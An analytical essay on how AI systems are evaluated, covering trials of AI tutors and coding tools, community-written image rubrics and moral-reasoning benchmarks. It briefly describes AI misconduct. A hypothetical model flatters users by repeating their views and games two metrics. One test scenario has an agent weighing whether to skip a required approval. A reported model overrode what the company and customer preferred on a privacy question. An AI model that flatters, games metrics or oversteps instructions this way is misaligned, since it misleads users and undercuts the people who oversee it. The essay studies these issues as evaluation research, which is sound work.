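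The university's provost, who coauthored the study, told Inside Higher Ed that the research had produced no clear findings, and the university has put the wider rollout on hold. The researchers compared everyone in classes with access to the assistant with everyone in classes without it, although *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) describes a comparison of users with nonusers. Students with the weakest high school grades tended to use the assistant most, so comparing users with nonusers could have made it look harmful even if it had no effect.

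A second study by Liu shows the opposite risk. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Arizona middle schoolers who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or never. The study did not randomly assign students to use the tutor, so those who used it more may simply have been more motivated.

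### Why the results differ

Total practice time doesn't explain the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. The Tennessee students did about half an hour of extra practice a week, or some 18 hours if they kept that up for a 36-week school year, slightly more than the 15 hours in Sierra Leone. Yet each hour in Sierra Leone came with about four times the gain. (The comparison is rough, because one SD is not the same amount of mathematics in both places.)

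Students spent those hours very differently. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class discussed it afterward. In Tennessee, students mostly practiced without the AI tutor, Khanmigo. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier studies.

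The teaching that comparison students received also differed. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, and Google equates 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that students there typically progress by only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. Comparison classrooms in Sierra Leone continued with ordinary lessons, while many of Tennessee's comparison students already used other mathematics software. The Sierra Leone result may therefore include the benefit of tablets, pair work and better-planned lessons, though Google gave both groups of teachers the same training. A third group using tablets without AI would have shown how much Gemini added.

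The choice of outcome affects how much to trust each figure. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and had an outside firm run the tests. The firm calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. At Maryland, the outcome was a grade given by someone who knew which group the class was in.

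Some people also benefit more than others, which an average hides. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 SD for every SD of prior skill, so a student one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The weaker student is probably more like the remedial students in Tennessee.

None of these explanations requires one model to be better at mathematics than another. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own, which is hard to reconcile with the harm from unrestricted GPT-4 in the high school experiment. The exam carried a payment, so these students may have had more reason to learn the material than to get through the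 exercises.

*Access is Not Enough* reports that in two trials of an AI reading platform, nearly half of the elementary school students left to work alone never used it, even though their schools had set aside time. Getting students to use a tutor is not sufficient, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite work on such a platform in which human helpers increased use without raising achievement.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

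Users' own impressions would be a cheap substitute for a trial if they were accurate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR with 16 programmers who worked on large software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The measure was

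S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterward. The measured result was +19%. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, they believed AI had cut the time to 80, when it had really raised it to 119. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings.

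The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, and even the low end contradicts what the programmers believed. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of perceived usefulness, such as the one in which OpenAI's staff said how much headcount they would trade for AI agents. The slowdown itself applies more narrowly, because the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and needed less help than the newcomers whose times METR uses for its time horizons. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would also slow people down.

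### A trial that people avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated a time saving of 18% for the ten who returned from the first trial and 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

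A trial can miss most of AI's effect if participants withhold tasks from it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will show a saving of about 8%.

The data show some sign of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where programmers had expected AI to help most. Programmers probably expected AI to save even more time on the withheld tasks, but nobody measured those tasks. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding up programmers by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

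AI agents also made time harder to record. A programmer might start an agent on one task and spend the next hour on another, and it isn't obvious which task the hour should count toward.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids several of these problems, since no one had to give up AI or got to choose an easy task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone spent eight hours making the same training program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models with each other, it doesn't show how much either one improves on working without AI.

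Making individuals faster doesn't necessarily make their organization faster, either. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output rose less than programmers' productivity did. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. A trial that times only programmers as they write code would miss the extra work for reviewers.

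### Letting a community write the standard

An AI system can affect people who never use it. A picture of a ceremonial boat or a blind person's cane can shape how others see the community that uses these objects. Preference votes are a poor way to judge such pictures. Suppose one model draws a Kerala snake boat correctly and another draws a more glamorous generic boat. If the 2% of voters who know snake boats all choose the first picture, but 60% of the other voters choose the second, the wrong boat wins with almost 59% of the vote.

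Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked people to define a good picture of objects from their own communities. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and with current and former residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The British group discussed a guide cane and an electronic braille notetaker, the Kerala group a snake boat and a white and gold saree, and the Tamil Nadu group a drum and a board game called pallanguzhi. The researchers turned the participants' knowledge and wishes into rubrics. In Wallach and colleagues' framework, the communities helped write the systematized concept, which test builders usually write themselves.

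The researchers then explored whether an AI model could apply the rubrics to new pictures, and they ran into several limitations. A written rubric doesn't give an outside grader the experience it is based on. Anyone who can count can check whether a pallanguzhi board has the usual two rows of seven pits. A grader that has seen few examples will find it much harder to judge whether a saree hangs as it should, or whether someone is holding a cane as a blind person would. Johnson and colleagues point out that a model trained mainly on Western images may grade pictures from other cultures badly. A better rubric can correct a wrong definition, but it won't help a grader that doesn't recognize what the rubric describes. Community members would need to grade a sample themselves to find out which items a model can grade well.

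The rubrics also don't necessarily represent everyone in these communities. Another group from Kerala, for example, might want a different picture of the boat. The researchers, who belong to the communities, selected the objects, and they treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives.

### Results that outlast the model

Trial results, like delayed outcomes in research, often arrive after the model is obsolete. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results on a tool built on GPT-4o, which was by then more than two years old. METR's first trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar models, which newer ones had far surpassed within a year. Google let students switch to a newer version of Gemini partway through its trial, so its result applies to the product as schools would use it rather than to any particular model.

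Precise estimates also require large trials. The margin of error in Sierra Leone was about 0.23 SD on either side. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly five times as many classrooms, or more than 250. Comparing two successive models would require at least that precision, because the second is unlikely to teach twice as well as the first.

Findings about people should last longer than findings about a model. When the next model arrives, some students will probably still not ask for help, some programmers will still misjudge their own speed, and some reviewers will still be unable to keep up. These findings limit what we can infer about AI's benefits from a rising benchmark score, but they don't show that AI's abilities have stopped growing.

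Trials of tutors can also provide a human baseline measured in the same unit, which most AI tests lack. Oreopoulos and Low put the average benefit of human tutoring at about 0.3 SD, and intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, compared with about $15 for the program in Tennessee. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organization's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the estimate of 0.14 SD for students who took part for a full year. His figure is the right one for a school that can keep its students in the program. The smaller figure of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is better for predicting what happens when a district adopts the program.

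Students rarely asked Khanmigo anything, but the difference between it and a human tutor should still count as a limitation of the AI, because getting reluctant students to work is part of a tutor's job. A good human tutor notices that a student is stuck and doesn't wait for a question. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 so that it starts automatically during practice.

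## Evaluating moral reasoning when people disagree about morality

Researchers could judge AI tutors by students' exam scores because nearly everyone wants students to learn mathematics. A score for moral ability also needs a standard, but people disagree about what that standard should be. If a model says that eating meat is wrong, one grader may mark the answer correct and another incorrect, even though both applied the test properly.

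### Disagreements about facts, application and values

Suppose a woman with dementia keeps asking where her husband is. He died two years ago, and her daughters ask an AI model whether to tell her. They might disagree about the facts, with one expecting their mother to forget within an hour and grieve again each time she is told, and the other expecting her to remember. They might agree about the facts, and agree that they owe her respect, but disagree about whether respect requires telling her the truth. Or they might disagree about values, because one thinks honesty matters in itself and the other thinks it matters only when it does people good.

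Doctors can say how likely the mother is to remember, so a model's answer to the factual question can be wrong. There may be no single right way to apply a shared value, but an argument that ignores the mother's distress is clearly worse than one that considers it. Only the disagreement about values leaves an evaluator without a neutral answer key. If people in a survey split 55 to 45 on the daughters' question, the evaluator couldn't tell from the result whether the minority had different values or had only misunderstood dementia.

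Test builders have mostly taken their standard either from moral theories, such as utilitarianism, or from people's own judgments, sometimes collected from social media. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) draws this distinction between benchmarks.

### Suitable judgments for suitable reasons

In a 2026 paper in Nature, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argue that evaluators should test moral competence rather than moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of coauthor Joshua May's university, a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers and is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

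A model that advises a doctor to respect a patient's refusal of treatment is usually giving good advice. But if it gives the same advice about a patient who is delirious with fever, it has probably learned to associate refusals with respect without considering whether the patient can make a decision. Evaluators can't test every situation a model will meet, so Haas and colleagues regard competence as the best evidence that it will also perform well in untested situations.

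Haas and colleagues name three main obstacles. The first is imitation, which they call the facsimile problem. Models have read the famous dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be a copy. They suggest new questions designed to prevent guessing, such as one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which few people will have discussed online. They also warn that models are brittle. In one study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended, so evaluators should repeat each scenario in different words and formats.

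The second obstacle is that morality has many dimensions. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the party is on a Monday or a Tuesday. The suggested test swaps details in and out of a scenario to see whether the model responds only to the relevant ones. Existing results are mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models did better than non-experts on standard short cases, but several did worse when the important features were buried in other detail. Emotional details with no bearing on a case can shift models' judgments by more than 30%, according to research that Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*

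The third obstacle is pluralism, meaning that moral views differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop evaluations specific to each culture.

Because people disagree about morality, the detail-swapping test is most useful with details whose relevance nobody disputes. Everyone agrees that the day of the week is irrelevant, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether we owe less to a starving child far away than to one drowning in front of us. An evaluator who lists distance as an irrelevant detail has taken a side in that debate.

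Some people would also reject the word "competence". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that competence in a strong sense requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack. Haas and colleagues use a weaker sense that evaluators can test. May doubts that current models are competent even in that sense, but thinks future ones might be.

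### The same dilemma in different words

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether models decide consistently, without specifying which decisions are right. Nine models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and can enter an emergency code or wait for the approval its instructions require. In another, it decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a financial company how it uses personal data, and the agent can answer or just send a link to the privacy policy. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times.

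Libert and colleagues scored four properties from the results. A model is stable if rewording the scenario doesn't change how often it acts. It is monotonic if raising the stakes moves its decisions in one direction only, and decisive if it nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation. If *p* is the share of runs in which it acts, decisiveness is

D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p) across the levels of stakes

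so a model that acts half the time scores 0. The fourth property, Pareto viability, comes from extra versions in which everyone involved prefers one option and the authorities permit it. A model does well if it chooses that option. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four.

Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording alone caused changes of up to 99 percentage points in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted, and for eight of the nine models the largest change exceeded 50 points. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

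Models could make opposite choices and both score well. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for a link 85% to 90% of the time. They scored 0.81 and 0.80.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scenarios without a human baseline are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Wording affects people too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a health program described as saving 200 of 600 lives for certain, but only 22% chose the same program when it was described as letting 400 die. A swing of 99 points is still far larger than that 50-point difference, and it is a good reason not to judge a model from one version of a dilemma.

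### Grading reasons against a rubric

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's moral reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 grading criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice on, for example, whether to force down a bad meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, the AI itself must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

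Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A perfect answer meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. If a dilemma had criteria weighted +3, +2, +1 and −2, an answer that met the +3 and +1, missed the +2 and avoided the −2 would get six of the eight available points, or 75%. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

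Chiu and colleagues graded the written reasoning of 14 models, using summaries where companies kept the full reasoning private. On average, the reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The scores had almost no correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings or with tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, though with so few models the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones in the same family, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. If so, the benchmark partly measures how much a model writes.

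A rubric could also favor one side of a dilemma. To check, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, and other experts write equally good ones for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that people who disagree about a verdict can do equally well on the same rubric, and that good reasoning can score well below 1.

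Each of the 150 dilemmas in a companion set specifies which moral theory the model should apply. This avoids much of the disagreement about values, because a Kantian and a utilitarian can often agree about what utilitarianism implies. Models averaged 65.9% with Kant's ethics of duty, 64.8% with Bentham's utilitarianism and 58.0% with Aristotle's virtue ethics.

Zhu and Lazar think the main benchmark underrates models. Experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44% of the criteria too specific. Others combined several requirements. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the overly specific criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

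The rise shows how much the score depends on the rubric's wording, but 89.3 isn't necessarily the better figure. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, only about a point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Either small models reason about these dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the new criteria are too easy to reveal the difference. Philosophers could check a sample of the rewritten criteria to see whether a weak analysis would pass them.

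Even a perfect rubric doesn't solve the facsimile problem, because it can be used to grade only the reasons a model writes down. A model could write an excellent analysis but reach its verdict in some other way.

### Comparing models with the spread of opinion

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used the public's moral judgments as their standard. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 judgments from commenters, about 32 per dilemma. They kept the full split of verdicts, whereas earlier studies often kept only the most popular one. They then asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human judgments and measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behavior acceptable.

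The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 25 percentage points, and a panel that mixed answers from several models had a gap of 22. Models came close to people when nearly all commenters agreed, but the gap for OpenAI's models was about 34 points on the most divided dilemmas. This was because they often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually that the behavior was acceptable.

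Chance explains some of this gap. If a dilemma divides people evenly, and 32 people and 32 runs of a perfectly matched model each judge it, the shares giving a particular verdict will still differ by about 10 percentage points on average. The models also read a different text from the commenters, because Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each story to stop models from recalling the original posts. If the retelling dropped an important detail, any disagreement this caused would look like a difference in values.

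The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values that people tend to raise on each topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3%.

Commenters on one English-language forum don't represent humanity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would respond. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.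 The pattern remained when the researchers asked in local languages.

These errors are easier to interpret than the gap on Reddit dilemmas, because the average Moroccan answer is a fact, and a wrong estimate of it is a mistake whatever one thinks of Moroccan values. But averages hide disagreement within a country. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had answered 3.

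*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country brings a model's answers closer to the distribution of answers there, a comparison that preserves the variation in opinion within each country. It puts 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, in 13 combinations of language and country. The survey answers date from 2017 to 2022, so a model that correctly described a later change of opinion would score worse.

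### Two metrics that rank models in opposite orders

Suppose a question divides people 55 to 45. Model A always gives the majority answer, so it agrees with 55% of people. Model B gives the majority answer 55% of the time, at random, and the minority answer otherwise. Its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person is 50.5%, because both give the majority answer (0.55 × 0.55) or both give the minority answer (0.45 × 0.45). A does better on agreement, but B does better when we compare the distribution of each model's answers with the public's, which B matches exactly and A misses by 45 points.

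Both metrics are reasonable, since model A is better for predicting a stranger's answer and model B is better for simulating a survey of a thousand people. But A leads by only 4.5 points on agreement, while B leads by 45 points on the distribution, so adding the two scores would nearly always favor B.

Now add Model C, which guesses what each user already believes and repeats it back.

| Model | Agreement with the user | Distance from the distribution |
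|---|---|---|
| A: always the majority answer | 55% | 45 points |
| B: answers in proportion | 50.5% | 0 |
| C: repeats the user's own view | 100% | 0 |

C scores highest on both metrics if its guesses are right, even though it flatters users and is useless as an adviser. Evaluators can guard against this by hiding users' opinions from the model or by checking whether its answer changes when a user states an opinion.

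Consistency gives yet another result. On Libert and colleagues' measure, A could score 1, but B could score only 0.32 even with perfect marks on the other three properties, because its decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.01. A developer can't train one model both to be decisive and to reproduce the spread of opinion by varying its answers, so somebody has to choose between the standards.

### Choosing a standard

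Majority opinion is the simplest standard, and democracies settle many moral questions with it, but majorities can be badly wrong. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and a benchmark built on their views would have penalized a model for defending such marriages.

One response is to use public opinion only where people agree. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this when judging how human a chatbot's conversation sounds, rather than its morality. Where human raters agree, the AI judge has to agree with them, and where they differ, its judgment only has to be reasonable. A moral benchmark built this way could penalize a model for approving of torture for fun, without setting a correct answer to questions that split people 55 to 45. This would protect reasonable minority views on divided questions, but it wouldn't guard against a mistake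 that nearly everyone makes.

Using people's approval as the standard also has a practical problem. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgment if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Raters therefore shouldn't know who wrote the judgments they are rating.

Rewarding a model for matching the distribution of human judgments preserves minority views, but it also rewards the model for reproducing people's mistakes. If a tenth of commenters misread a story, a perfect score requires the model to misread it one time in ten. Lin and colleagues add that the method gives no credit for a reasonable judgment that nobody in the sample made. Defenders can reply that the aim is to describe opinion, and that a model can do this in one answer by explaining how people divide and why, without picking a side at random.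 This works for an adviser but not for the agent at the chemical plant, which has to either enter the code or wait.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues that reasonable people disagree too much for a moral answer key to exist, and proposes judging whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent. Consistency alone is not enough, since a fanatic who applies one cruel principle to every case is consistent. Evaluators also have to judge the quality of the reasons, which gives power to whoever writes the rubric. Of the experts who wrote MoReBench's criteria, 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

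Libert and colleagues defend consistency as a minimum requirement under any moral standard. The best argument for grading a model's reasons is that people who disagree can often recognize each other's good arguments. METR's philosophical-argument task relies on the same assumption. On MoReBench, responses that reached opposite conclusions scored equally, which supports this assumption, but only for dilemmas that the benchmark's creators considered open. These scores don't show that the rubric would be fair to a view that none of its experts took seriously.

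The last option is to stop looking for the right standard and agree on a fair way to set one. People often accept an election result they dislike because they trust the count. The difficulty is that they can also disagree about who should vote and how to combine the votes. Suppose three equal groups rank three values:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
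| Group 2 | Kindness | Loyalty | Honesty |
| Group 3 | Loyalty | Honesty | Kindness |

If two-thirds of people put honesty above kindness, two-thirds put kindness above loyalty, and two-thirds put loyalty above honesty, majority voting cannot rank the three values. Libert and colleagues cite more general results of this kind and doubt that a single system can be fair to everyone with a stake in it.

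Legislatures face the same problem and still pass laws. They follow known rules about the order of votes, publish their reasons and can revise their decisions later. A benchmark could similarly have a panel drawn from the people an AI system affects, a public record of minority views and a date for revision. The community workshops on pictures of cultural objects were a small step in this direction. For an agent that has to act, a fair procedure seems the best of the four standards, because somebody must choose the rule it follows and the people affected should be able to challenge that choice. Consistency tests are worth running first, since an agent that changes its decision when someone rewords the instructions can't follow any rule reliably.

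### Findings that contain a value judgment

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova has studied a similar problem in research on happiness. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she calls an empirical finding a "mixed claim" if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test the claim "long commutes reduce well-being" with data, but only after deciding what it means for a life to go well.

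"This model became more morally competent last year" is also a mixed claim, because it includes a value judgment. Evaluators could instead report that the model met 60% of the criteria that a group of experts wrote, which even someone who rejects the criteria can check. But customers want to know whether they can trust a model's moral judgment, and they will read the 60% as an answer, so the value judgment remains but is unstated. *Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning many conflicting moral views into a portable principle, label or score. In its example, Anthropic makes many of the value choices earlier, when it picks the principles, prompts and thresholds.

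Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims. She thinks these claims can be objective if researchers state their value assumptions, check whether people with different values would dispute those assumptions, and, if they would, consult the people concerned.

MoReBench's criteria for harmless advice penalize recommending anything illegal, but many of us admire people who broke the law to hide refugees from murderous governments. To check whether this affects the results, an evaluator could score the models again without the criteria about illegality. If the ranking stays the same, people on both sides of the argument about lawbreaking can accept it. If it changes, the evaluator can publish both rankings and state the assumption behind each.

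A moral benchmark can be objective in the sense that its results don't depend on the private values of whoever runs it, but it can't be free of values. Consultation won't always produce agreement, and when it doesn't, evaluators should report several scores and state the assumptions behind each.

### Whether AGI includes moral ability

Many definitions of AGI refer to what people can do, and people make moral judgments all the time. A nurse, judge or manager who couldn't make them would be bad at the job. Burnell and colleagues already include social cognition among their ten faculties, and recognizing that a remark would humiliate someone is close to a moral ability.

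*AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence* (Geudens, 2026) argues that a system isn't general if it can question its methods but not its goals. Geudens wants tests of AGI to include "normative generality", the ability to recognize that a goal is incoherent, destructive, based on a false premise or unworthy of pursuit. Evaluators could test parts of this ability without settling any moral dispute. For example, they could ask a system to reduce accidents at a junction by removing its warning signs, cite a study with an obvious error as justification, and see whether the system objects. But to test whether a system can recognize an unworthy goal, they would need to know which goals are worthy.

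The main argument against including moral ability is that understanding morality differs from acting on it. A skilled con artist may understand trust and guilt better than most honest people. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's alignment with human values out of their ten faculties and class it as a "propensity", which describes what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

Combining capability and moral conduct in one score could also be dangerous. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score replaced one of its ten domains with moral conduct. A ruthless system that was perfect at everything else would score 90%, and so would a well-behaved one that failed only mathematics. Anyone using the score as a warning would think the ruthless system was further from AGI because it behaved badly, even though that behavior is a reason for more concern.

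It makes sense to test a system's moral understanding and report separately on how it acts on that understanding. People can notice what matters in a situation, work out what a given theory would imply or a given community would say about it, and see when a new fact changes the case. A measure that claims to cover the range of human abilities should include these.

It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or fails to act on it. In one version of the privacy scenario, the legal team warned that the company's internal documents contained errors, and the customer asked to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on giving the details itself. It may have failed to see that the new information settled the matter, or it may have seen this and disclosed the details anyway. An evaluator could describe the same situation in a separate run and ask which option everyone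 involved now prefers. If the model answers correctly but still discloses the details when it has to act, it has the ability and the problem is in its behavior.
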